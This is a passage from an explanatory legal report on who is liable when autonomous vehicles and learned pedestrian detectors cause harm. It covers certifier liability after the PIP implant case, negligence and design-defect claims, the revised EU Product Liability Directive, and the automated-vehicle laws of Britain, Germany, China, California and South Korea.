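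Private certifiers do not have a government's immunity, and the European litigation over breast implants tested how far they are liable. The French manufacturer PIP secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. It went into liquidation in 2010, and its founder went to prison. Because PIP could no longer pay, many women with the implants sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV had visited the factory eight times in ten years, always with notice. It had not examined PIP's purchase records, which might have revealed the industrial silicone, or had any implants tested.

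In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Elisabeth Schmitt's claim in 2017, but ruled in a health insurer's case in 2020 that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent. TÜV maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too.

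There is a good argument for making certifiers pay, since they may be the only solvent party left and the prospect of thousands of claims would encourage them to make unannounced inspections. But a certifier that earns a modest fee and risks ruin may refuse anything unfamiliar, or demand documents that protect it without making the product safer. The Court of Justice's rule seems a fair compromise when the manufacturer is honest, but it gives a dishonest one a reason to hide warning signs from the certifier. This is easy with software. PIP had to buy drums of silicone, whereas a developer could replace an approved detector overnight, and an authority would find out only by checking the version running in vehicles on the road.

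### Does approval protect the maker in court?

Complying with a safety standard usually helps a manufacturer in court but does not rule out liability. The American vehicle safety statute expressly provides that complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law. A jury can treat compliance as evidence that a car was reasonably safe and still find it defective, because a standard is often only a minimum. However, a claim fails if a verdict for the plaintiff would conflict with the regulator's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because the government had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints.

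Manufacturers of medical devices can get much stronger protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure, and the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval barred the patient's claims that its design and warnings were inadequate. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer departed from what the FDA approved. The protection generally does not extend to devices that the FDA cleared because they were similar to an existing product, and most AI-enabled devices reach the American market that way. The reasoning is that a jury should not second-guess a thorough review, but if the review was wrong, the patient may be unable to get compensation from either the manufacturer or the regulator.

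European product liability law gives manufacturers a narrower defence, for defects that result from complying with a legal requirement. A carmaker could use it if the law had required the dangerous feature. The UN rules will seldom require anything so specific, because they let the developer choose its own design and argue that it is safe. Approval under them would show a court that an authority had accepted that argument. The injured person's lawyer could still try to show that the argument was wrong, or that the version in the van was not the approved one.

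## What must an injured person prove?

A person injured by an autonomous system can usually sue, claiming that somebody was careless, that the product was defective, or both. Learned components make both claims harder to prove.

The difficulties are easier to see if the woman hit by the delivery van loses her easiest claim. Suppose that the depot had cleaned the camera that evening. The van was running version 2 of its detector, which had been retrained for cyclists and found only 92% of people under street lights, below the required 93%. The developer had installed this version because its overall score had improved. The van braked too late and broke her leg, and she now has to sue the developer.

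### Suing for carelessness

In England she would have to prove each element of negligence on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

An injured pedestrian should have little trouble proving that the defendant owed her a duty of care. Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan (2019) note in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* that this duty is rarely in dispute when the defendant is a driver. A company that makes pedestrian detectors can also foresee that its carelessness might injure a pedestrian. The developer of a general-purpose image library that the company downloaded would have a better argument against owing her a duty.

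Breach is harder to prove. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa write in *Mind the Gaps: Logical English, Prolog, and Multi-agent Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* that carelessness and inattention are states of mind that only people can have. The court therefore has to examine what the engineers did months earlier, rather than how the van drove.

This change makes the claimant's case harder. English law holds even learner drivers to the standard of a competent driver, as the Court of Appeal did in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971) with a woman on her third lesson who had done her best. If a person had driven the van into someone on a lit street, a court could find a breach from the driving alone. But careful engineers can still produce a detector that misses people, so the claimant has to identify something they should have done differently.

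Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, because barrels seldom fall unless somebody has been careless. The inference is less convincing when a detector misses a person, because all detectors do so occasionally. California doesn't allow defendants to argue that the AI acted autonomously, but claimants there still have to prove breach and causation.

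The developer's own test showed that version 2 fell short of the requirement, which is good evidence of a breach if her lawyer can get it.

She must then prove that the breach made a difference. Under street lights, version 1 missed 56 of the 1,600 people in the test images, and version 2 missed 128. Suppose that version 2 missed everyone version 1 missed, plus 72 more. Those 72 are 56% of version 2's misses, so with no other evidence it is slightly more likely than not that version 1 would have found her. If version 1 had missed 70 people, which would still have met the requirement, the figure would be 45% and she would lose, even though the developer had been just as careless.

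Judges are wary of deciding individual cases on percentages like these. Running version 1 on the van's images would be better. If version 1 detects her early enough for the van to stop, she has her proof. This works only if the van saved the images and the developer kept version 1.

### The computer driver

In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver" to spare claimants most of this work. The Computer Driver would be negligent whenever it drove with less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would have shown in similar circumstances, and the maker would have to pay for that negligence.

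The woman's lawyer would then only have to show that a careful driver would have seen her under the street lights and stopped. The evidence would be the video, the van's speed and perhaps a reconstruction at the scene. Nobody would need to explain a neural network to the court, and it would not matter whether version 1 would have done better.

The standard would have been fairly easy to apply in Tempe and San Francisco, because the reports on both crashes already addressed what an attentive driver would have done.

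*A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) proposes keeping product liability for its more usual role and not making it the only remedy for everyday crashes. Cost is a good reason to do this. A lawyer cannot sensibly spend $200,000 on software experts to recover $30,000 for a broken wrist, but can afford to argue that a car should have stopped at a crossing.

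The proposal needs a statute. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers, so replacing a driver with equipment makes that division less clear. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, argue that a computer-driver category would keep responsibility for liability rules from gradually shifting to the federal government.

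Cars that share the driving with a person need further rules. Widen and Koopman, in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, define four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and set out when responsibility passes from machine to human. They also limit when the maker can blame the human for contributing to a crash, because otherwise a maker could benefit from a car that hands back control just before impact.

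Human drivers get no credit for the crashes they avoid. Someone who has driven safely for thirty years still has to compensate the pedestrian they carelessly hit yesterday. This is a reply to the objection that a machine might cause fewer crashes than people do, yet its maker would have to pay for its strange mistakes and get no credit for the crashes it prevented. It also fits Koopman and Widen's view that a lower average risk does not excuse negligent driving.

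Comparison with a careful human is less useful when a machine could have done better than any human. If a child runs out from behind a parked lorry, a self-driving van's radar might detect her before a driver could. A van that did not respond to the radar and hit her would have driven no worse than a careful human, so her family would need a product claim. Many robots also do jobs for which there is no careful human to compare them with.

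### Calling the detector defective

A product claim concerns the product rather than the engineers' conduct. In the United States, a product can be defective in its manufacture, its warnings or its design, though the details vary by state.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked brake disc. Every van carries the same trained weights, the numbers that determine how the detector behaves, so a missed pedestrian does not usually mean that one van's copy was faulty. The woman could argue that the intended design was a detector that finds 93% of people and that version 2 departed from it. The developer would reply that 93% was a target and that version 2 was what it meant to install. A warning would not have helped a passing pedestrian, so she will probably have to rely on a design defect.

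Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test helps the injured pedestrian, because most people expect a van to stop for someone in plain view on a lit street. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. The developer would argue that nobody has everyday experience of detectors. The pedestrian's lawyer should therefore focus on how people expect a van to behave around pedestrians, rather than on how the detector should perform.

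Under the other main test, from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the van not reasonably safe. Some states require this proof, while others, including Florida, where the Benavides jury found against Tesla, do not.

For a circular saw, the alternative design might include a blade guard. An alternative is harder to identify for a learned detector, because nobody chose its millions of weights one by one. It makes more sense to treat the design as the choices that produced the weights than as the weights themselves, and to ask what a developer could reasonably have chosen before the crash. If the weights were the design, nearly every miss would be a defect, because in hindsight the developer could have trained the detector on pictures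 of that very accident until it detected the injured person.

| Possible alternative | How she could test it | The developer's likely reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep version 1 | Run it on the saved images | It was worse at detecting cyclists |
| Install another model trained at the same time | Find it in the model development log and run it | It failed a different requirement |
| Accept weaker evidence that an object is a person | Change one setting and run the detector again | The van would brake hard for shadows |
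| Train on more people carrying boxes | Pay an expert to retrain the model | The new model might miss other people |
| Drive more slowly at night | Calculate the stopping distance | The service would be too slow to be useful |

The first two alternatives are the most convincing because the models already exist. A model development log in effect lists alternative designs with their test scores. By contrast, a model retrained by her expert did not exist before the crash, and two training runs on the same data can produce models with different weaknesses.

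If the developer fixes the fault after the crash, the fixed version is the most obvious alternative design. American federal courts generally do not allow a later fix as proof of a defect, because companies might then hesitate to make fixes. A court can still admit evidence of the fix to show that it was feasible, if the developer disputes that.

### Six deaths instead of ten

Retraining can make a system safer overall and still endanger people whom the old version protected. Suppose that it cuts fatal misses from 10 to 6 per 100 million miles. In four of the six, the old version would have failed too, but in the other two it would have stopped in time. (These invented rates are terrible. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles.)

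To prove a defect, the two victims' families will want to present the old version as the reasonable alternative design, since it would have saved both. But under the *Restatement*'s commentary, an alternative does not qualify if it would have introduced other dangers of equal or greater size. The old version kills ten people, so it does not qualify.

The families could propose that the van run both versions and brake if either detects a person. In this example, fatal misses would then occur only in the four situations where both versions fail to detect the person. The combination would also brake for more false alarms, and some of that braking might cause fatal crashes. The families would have a good argument only if this extra braking killed fewer than two people per 100 million miles, because the combination would then be safer than the new version alone.

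Under the consumer-expectation test, the families could argue that nobody expects an update to make a van stop detecting people it could detect before. That argument is persuasive, but some of the other four deaths would surprise the public just as much.

A negligence claim would depend on what the developer did. Suppose it found the two weaknesses before release and needed a month to fix them, while the fleet drove 10 million miles a month. If it waited, the old version would cause one death on average that month. If it released the new version, the average would be 0.6. The developer would therefore be right to release the new version while it worked on the fix, perhaps keeping the vans away from the two dangerous situations. A developer that had compared only the totals would be easier to criticise, because it would not have known there was anything to fix.

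A court using the computer-driver standard would ask whether a careful human would have avoided each death. If so, the families would win, regardless of what the old version could do.

These rules also give the developer different reasons to install the update. Assume that a careful driver would have avoided every death in the example.

| When the developer must pay | Deaths it pays for with the old version | Deaths it pays for with the new version |
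| --- | --- | --- |
| The update caused the failure | 0 | 2 |
| It had a version that was safer overall and would have saved the victim | 6 | 0 |
| A careful driver would have avoided the death | 10 | 6 |

The first rule would be a bad one, despite its appeal to the two families, because it makes the developer pay for an update that saves four lives. The second rewards the update but leaves the families of all six remaining victims with nothing. The third compensates everyone and still rewards the update. If each death cost the developer $10 million, it would pay $1 per mile with the old version and 60 cents with the new one. Those costs might keep the vans off the road altogether, but vans with death rates this high should not be operating.

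Under the third rule, a developer can be right to release an update and still owe money to the people the update harms.

### The EU's new product rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved this date by a day, so some guides give the wrong one. Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new ones. Companies may therefore argue about whether retraining a detector brings an older van under the directive.

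A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness or find an alternative design. Software now counts as a product whether it comes on a device, as a download or through the cloud, as Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) explains. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024). So does a company that builds a product for its own use, which should cover a robotaxi firm that never sells a car. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

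If the van and its detector come from different companies, the woman can claim the full amount from either, provided that the detector was defective and made the van defective. The companies can then argue between themselves about who bears the cost. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the companies owe her, so on the original facts the depot's missed cleaning would not reduce her claim, although her own carelessness could.

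#### Learning and updates

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This would be a large loophole for learned systems, but the directive mostly closes it. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. The manufacturer also loses the defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

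Control includes the ability to send updates, so a developer that can retrain the van's detector remotely remains liable for the detector as it changes. If a company gives up that ability to avoid liability, but sells a machine that keeps learning and that nobody can correct, a court might well find that the machine was defective from the start.

Another company that substantially modifies the van outside the original maker's control and puts it back into service legally counts as a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, expects the same for a business that adapts an open-source program and sells it under its own name.

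#### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in stages:

1. If the woman offers enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and take account of trade secrets. The court can also demand the material in a form that people can easily understand, so the developer could not simply send her a hard disk full of sensor data.
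2. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused it.
4. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause such injuries.
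5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows that what it presumes is likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. A van that suddenly accelerates in a car park has obviously malfunctioned. A malfunction is less obvious when a van brakes half a second late for someone who steps off a kerb, so the woman may need the last stage.

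That stage should matter more in some countries than in others. Where claimants ordinarily only have to show that something is more likely than not, showing that a defect is "likely" comes close to proving it. In Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced, the stage could make a big difference. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's chambers of industry and commerce called for fair procedures in the country's disclosure rules in DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

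These rules do not help with a negligence claim, such as one against the fleet company over its depot. The EU abandoned a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

#### Defences

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The developer of a learned system can't use this defence just because it didn't know about the defect, or because nobody can predict every mistake the system will make. Tests with people carrying large boxes would have revealed the van's weakness, so the defence should fail even if nobody at the company thought of running them. The developer also has to keep up with new knowledge for as long as it controls the product.

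A component maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the vehicle maker's instructions. A detector supplier might use this defence if the vehicle maker had told it to optimise for daylight only.

EU countries can remove the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

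#### What the money covers

Suppose that the woman's flat box held a mirror and that the crash also wiped the phone in her pocket.

| Loss | Can its owner recover it under the directive? |
| --- | --- |
| Her broken leg, or trauma that doctors recognise as a medical condition | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | If national law allows it |
| Family photos on the phone | Yes |
| The mirror, if it was for her home | Yes |
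| The mirror, if she used it only for work | No |
| Damage to the van | No |
| The fleet company's lost deliveries | No |

The new law removes the old exclusion for the first €500 of property damage. It covers only damage suffered by individuals, so a company whose software agent deletes its customer records would have to rely on its contract or some other law. A job applicant rejected by faulty screening software also gets no compensation under the new law unless the rejection leads to a covered kind of harm.

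An injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. Her right normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury takes a long time to appear.

#### Which countries are ready

Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith counted three countries that had done so by late summer. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, Januschewsky reports, but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

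| Latest reported stage | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Draft law in October | Austria |
| Early steps by late summer | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

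Some of these countries may have passed laws since. One private party generally cannot sue another under a directive until the country has put it into national law, so a pedestrian in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old national rules. Courts must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

National versions of the directive may also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals require less than "excessive difficulties" for the last presumption to apply. The directive does not expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether the lower threshold is valid.

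### Does the law reward keeping fewer records?

Almost every engineering record could help either side.

| Record | How it could help the woman | How it could help the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety requirements | Version 2 fell short of them | A version that met them looks carefully made |
| Model development log | It lists safer models that the developer rejected | It gives good reasons for rejecting them |
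| Test results for each lighting condition | The developer could have known about the weakness | The developer looked for weaknesses and found none |
| Event log and images | She was in view long enough for the van to stop | She stepped out too late for anyone to stop |
| Archived version 1 | It finds her in the saved images | It misses her too |
| Release approval | A named manager accepted the risk | The manager had good evidence that it was small |

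A company cannot know in advance which side a record will favour. American companies must preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, so deleting a record after a crash is risky. If a company destroys electronic data to keep it from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable to the company. But a company that never made a record has nothing to preserve. Similarly, the EU directive lets a court order disclosure only of evidence "at the defendant's disposal".

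In an ordinary negligence claim, a company benefits from having written less down, because the woman has to prove what the developer failed to do. Without the table of test results, she might never learn that version 2 was worse at night. Written warnings are particularly risky for a company in the United States, where proof that it knew about a danger can lead to punitive damages.

The incentive is weaker under the directive. Liability for a defective product doesn't depend on whether anyone knew of the defect, so an engineer's worried email matters less. Missing records can also hurt the developer, because they make it easier for the woman to show that proof is excessively difficult. If the court then presumes a defect, the developer needs evidence to rebut it, and it must also prove any defence it relies on. Under the directive's recitals, a product that lacks a legally required means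 of logging its operation counts as breaking a mandatory safety rule, which triggers a presumption of defect.

A company that thinks only about lawsuits would therefore keep good records of what its vans did and which tests they passed, but would discourage its engineers from writing down their doubts. Discouraging them would be bad for safety, because managers cannot act on concerns they never hear about.

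Reed Smith advises companies to find out where their design, testing and update records are and how quickly they could explain them, and to document how they respond to vulnerabilities. But it warns that many EU countries do not protect messages to a company's in-house lawyers from disclosure, which gives staff a reason to phone those lawyers instead of writing to them. There is no good evidence yet on whether companies are keeping fewer records as a result.

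## Which laws name in advance who answers?

Some legislatures have decided in advance who answers when an automated car causes harm. Elsewhere, courts have to apply traffic law that assumes a human driver. According to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025), India has no special statute, so its courts would probably hold the person at the wheel responsible unless that person could prove otherwise.

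A law of this kind has to specify who is punished when the car breaks the traffic rules and who pays when it hurts someone. Britain has a separate statute for each, while China's draft deals mainly with punishment.

### Britain: punishment

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary can authorise a car to drive itself only if a company takes general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. This company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. A public register will list the company responsible for each vehicle. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

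While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. This immunity covers only how the car drives. A user-in-charge can still be guilty of an offence for being drunk or leaving the car parked illegally. Someone who tampers with the equipment so that the system works on roads where it isn't authorised loses the immunity.

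The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also creates an offence of using an automated car in a dangerous state. It applies if a careful user would have seen the danger when switching the system on. An owner who set off with the cameras visibly crusted in salt might commit this offence. If somebody died, the maximum sentence would be life imprisonment.

A vehicle with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator, which must detect and deal with problems during the journey. For the invented delivery van, the operator would probably be the fleet company. Using such a vehicle without a licensed operator is punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to life if the vehicle kills someone.

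The harshest rules for companies concern information. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide required safety information. It has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. An individual can be imprisoned for up to five years, or up to 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of dangerous incident that accurate information would have warned about.

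The government can also require the company to nominate a person to be responsible for the information. If the company commits an offence, that person is guilty too unless they took all reasonable precautions themselves. So is any senior manager who consented to the offence. If Cruise had left the dragging out of a report required under this Act, prosecutors could have questioned the nominated person as well as charging the company.

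### Britain: compensation

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes a car's insurer liable for an accident that the car causes while driving itself. The injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer is liable even if the car was only a partial cause, but it can pay less if the injured person was careless.

If the owner has altered the software or ignored a safety-critical update, the policy can exclude the owner's own injuries. The insurer still pays an injured pedestrian and can then try to recover the money from the owner.

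The insurer can also recover from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. It still has to prove negligence or a defect, but it is better able to do so than the victim. An insurer that has paid 50 claims of $30,000 each has $1.5 million to recover, and one investigation might be enough for all of them.

If the insurer decides not to recover the cost from the manufacturer, it bears the cost itself and eventually passes it on to everyone who buys car insurance. The manufacturer then has less reason to fix the fault. Insurers could charge more to cover a car model that performs badly, but that would hurt its manufacturer only if buyers compared premiums when choosing a car.

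### When the British system starts

The 2024 Act is not yet in full operation. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it would be in the second half of 2027, with small-scale taxi and bus pilots from spring 2026. The government's page on the *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* still gives 2027.

The government cannot authorise any car under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The consultation on the draft statement closed on 9 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closes consultation*. The law firm Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* describes the statute as "light on detail" because it leaves much of the allocation of liability to later regulations.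 The government asked for evidence on those regulations until March 2026, but had not published its response when Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* appeared.

### Germany: the keeper pays

Germany started from an old rule in its Road Traffic Act. The keeper of a vehicle, usually the owner, is strictly liable for injuries that arise from its operation, whether or not the vehicle is automated. The main exception is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event. The keeper must carry insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

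This rule also applies when nobody is driving. The woman hit by the van could claim from the fleet company, as the van's keeper, whether or not the depot had cleaned the camera. Britain had no such rule, so it needed the 2018 Act to close the liability gap.

In 2017, Germany capped strict liability for automated driving at twice the usual limits, or €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident and €2 million for property damage. Victims who want more have to prove fault or a defect.

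The 2017 amendment also lets the driver of a car at roughly Level 3 turn away from the road, but the driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals. The driver must also take over without a signal if it is obvious that the system can no longer work as intended, for example because a tyre has burst. After an accident the driver is personally liable as well, unless they can show they were not at fault.

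A second amendment, in 2021, allowed cars without drivers in approved areas. Each needs a "technical supervisor", who must be human but can sit in a control room. The supervisor does not watch the road continuously. When the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can approve or reject. The supervisor must also be able to switch the system off.

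If a supervisor wrongly approves a manoeuvre, the law at least establishes whose job it was to decide. A court would still have to ask whether the supervisor could see enough to make that decision, a question also raised by the Waymo assistant's mistake about the school bus in Austin.

German law also requires a Level 3 car to record the time and place whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system malfunctions. The keeper must make sure that an injured person who needs these data for a claim can get them. The data are normally kept for six months, or for three years if the car was in an accident. For driverless vehicles, the keeper must store a longer list of data, including speed, weather, software status and commands from outside, and must do so after near misses as well as crashes. This goes further than the new UN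 recorder rules.

### China's draft: the carmaker takes the ticket

On 25 August 2026, China's legislature gave a first reading to a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on automated vehicles. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that, under the draft, the manufacturer or importer must deal with any traffic violation a car commits while its automated driving function is on. A manufacturer that thinks the automation had nothing to do with the violation has to prove that.

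In *道路交通安全法首次大修 为自动驾驶划定安全红线*, the law professor Zheng Zhifeng told the China Youth Daily reporter 刘 (2026) that existing rules rest on a driver's conduct and fault, so it makes little sense to look for a guilty driver when the system was driving.

The draft's clause covers only violations, though Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, describes it as moving liability for both violations and crashes to the carmaker when a Level 3 system is on. Zheng Fei, another law professor, advised the government on the chapter and told Sixth Tone, in *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*, that the chapter does not fully deal with compensation, product liability or criminal liability.

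Under the draft, when a car hits a pedestrian, compulsory insurance pays up to its limit and "the motor vehicle party" owes the rest. If that party was not at fault, it owes no more than 10%. The draft does not specify whether this party is the owner or the carmaker when the system is driving, or how a court should decide whether the system was at fault.

The penalty for a violation is also uncertain. The draft's ordinary fines for drivers are mostly 50 to 200 yuan (less than $30), too small to matter to a carmaker. The draft leaves the procedure for automated vehicles to the police ministry. As a stronger sanction, authorities can order a carmaker to suspend a system that poses a safety risk.

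A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law would require carmakers to make sure drivers cannot switch on an automated driving system outside its operating conditions (吴, 2026, *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律*). A rule like this might have prevented the Key Largo crash if it had covered Autopilot, but the draft treats a car with only driver assistance as an ordinary car. Xinhua put the share of passenger vehicles with Level 2 systems at 70.5% this year, while the first Level 3 cars have only begun to run in designated areas. Most Chinese drivers who use automation would therefore remain fully responsible for now.

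MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the public could comment until 26 September. Chinese bills usually go through three readings, and there was no sign of a second by early December.

### California's notices and South Korea's debate

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead. The company must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can consider it when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a permit.

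The notice is useful mainly as a record made by someone other than the company; it is not a fine. A hundred notices for the same mistake would be hard to explain away, and losing a permit would hurt a robotaxi firm far more than a ticket would. But if the department does nothing with the notices, the company will have been treated more leniently than a human driver.

California has no equivalent of Britain's insurer-pays-first rule. Companies need $5 million of insurance or similar cover to get a permit, but an injured person still has to establish a claim.

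South Korea is discussing whether to go further. At a parliamentary seminar on 10 August 2026, Kim Jong-gap, a director of the national road traffic authority, said that investigators should ask who had which role, powers and duties instead of who was driving. *자율주행차 사고 나면 누구 책임?* (설, 2026) reports that the candidates for responsibility included operators, manufacturers, remote assistants and repairers. Kim wants one law to cover everything from permits to punishment, with criminal liability depending on whether people did their jobs and not only on how bad the accident was.

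### One crash under four regimes

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself along a road at 60 mph. Its owner is in the driver's seat, reading email on the car's screen, as the system allows. Ahead, a man changing a wheel is partly in the car's lane. Four seconds before impact, the system prompts her to take over but does not slow the car. She looks up and reaches for the steering wheel too late. The car hits the man and breaks his pelvis.

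The table assumes that the system gives its user ten seconds to respond, and that China's draft has become law unchanged.

| | Who pays the man | Who bears the final cost | Who could be prosecuted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | The car's insurer, without proof of fault | The insurer, unless it can prove a claim against the manufacturer or someone else | Not the owner, for the way the car drove; the company or its managers, if they gave false safety information or withheld it |
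| Germany | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | The insurer, unless it can prove a claim against the manufacturer | The owner, if she should have reacted sooner; individual engineers or managers, if their carelessness caused the injury |
| China | Compulsory insurance up to its limit, then the "motor vehicle party" | Unclear, because the draft does not say who that party is | The carmaker must deal with any traffic violation; criminal liability for the injury is unclear |
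| California | The owner's insurer, the carmaker or both, after a settlement or lawsuit | Whoever a jury or settlement holds responsible, in shares | The owner, if she was criminally careless; in principle the company |

The man does best in Britain and Germany, where he does not have to find out whether the owner or the system was driving. In California he could face the same dispute as the Key Largo plaintiffs, in which the carmaker blames the owner and the owner blames the car.

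Companies rarely appear in the last column, partly for legal reasons. German criminal law does not apply to companies, although regulators can fine them. Britain and California can convict a company of a killing, but such cases are uncommon. In 2020 the California power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire its equipment started.

The Chinese criminal law scholar 皮 argues in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* that existing offences fit neither the manufacturer nor the user. A user who fails to take over, or takes over too late to change the outcome, would not be guilty of causing a traffic accident unless the legislature wrote a special rule. The article proposes making the manufacturer mainly responsible. It would have a duty to manage safety for as long as its cars are in use, and would be criminally liable if it seriously neglected that duty.

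### The moment of handover

All four regimes depend at some point on who was driving, which is hardest to determine in the last few seconds before a crash.

At 60 mph, the car covers about 107 metres in four seconds. A driver already watching the road might react in 1.5 seconds and, braking at 7 metres per second squared, stop with about 16 metres to spare. If the owner needs three seconds to look up from her email and work out what is happening, she will hit the man at about 41 mph. The warning is therefore too short for a driver who is using the system's main selling point, the freedom to look away from the road.

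The car, however, had enough room to stop by itself. The British Act deals with this quite well by requiring a warning period long enough for the user to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely until that period ends, and it must also cope if the user never responds. The Act does not give the period in seconds, so the argument over its length will move to the regulations and to each car's authorisation.

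The user's immunity lasts until the warning period ends. After that she can be guilty like any other driver, unless the offence resulted from the car's failure to respond safely when she didn't take over. If she takes over before the period ends and still hits the man, she is protected as long as the crash resulted from what the car had done and she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in those circumstances. This seems fair to someone who has to take over in an emergency.

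China is addressing the same problem through vehicle standards. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes draft rules from February 2026 that would require a Level 3 car to move out of the way of traffic and stop if its driver ignored a takeover request. The government has since issued a mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard*.

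Proving who answers is harder than naming them in advance. In a British criminal court, the user has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the warning period had not ended. The best evidence is in the car's log, and she may need the company's help to read it. If she says that the car failed to cope after the period ended, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. For traffic violations, China's draft puts less of a burden on the user, because the manufacturer has to prove that the automation was not involved.

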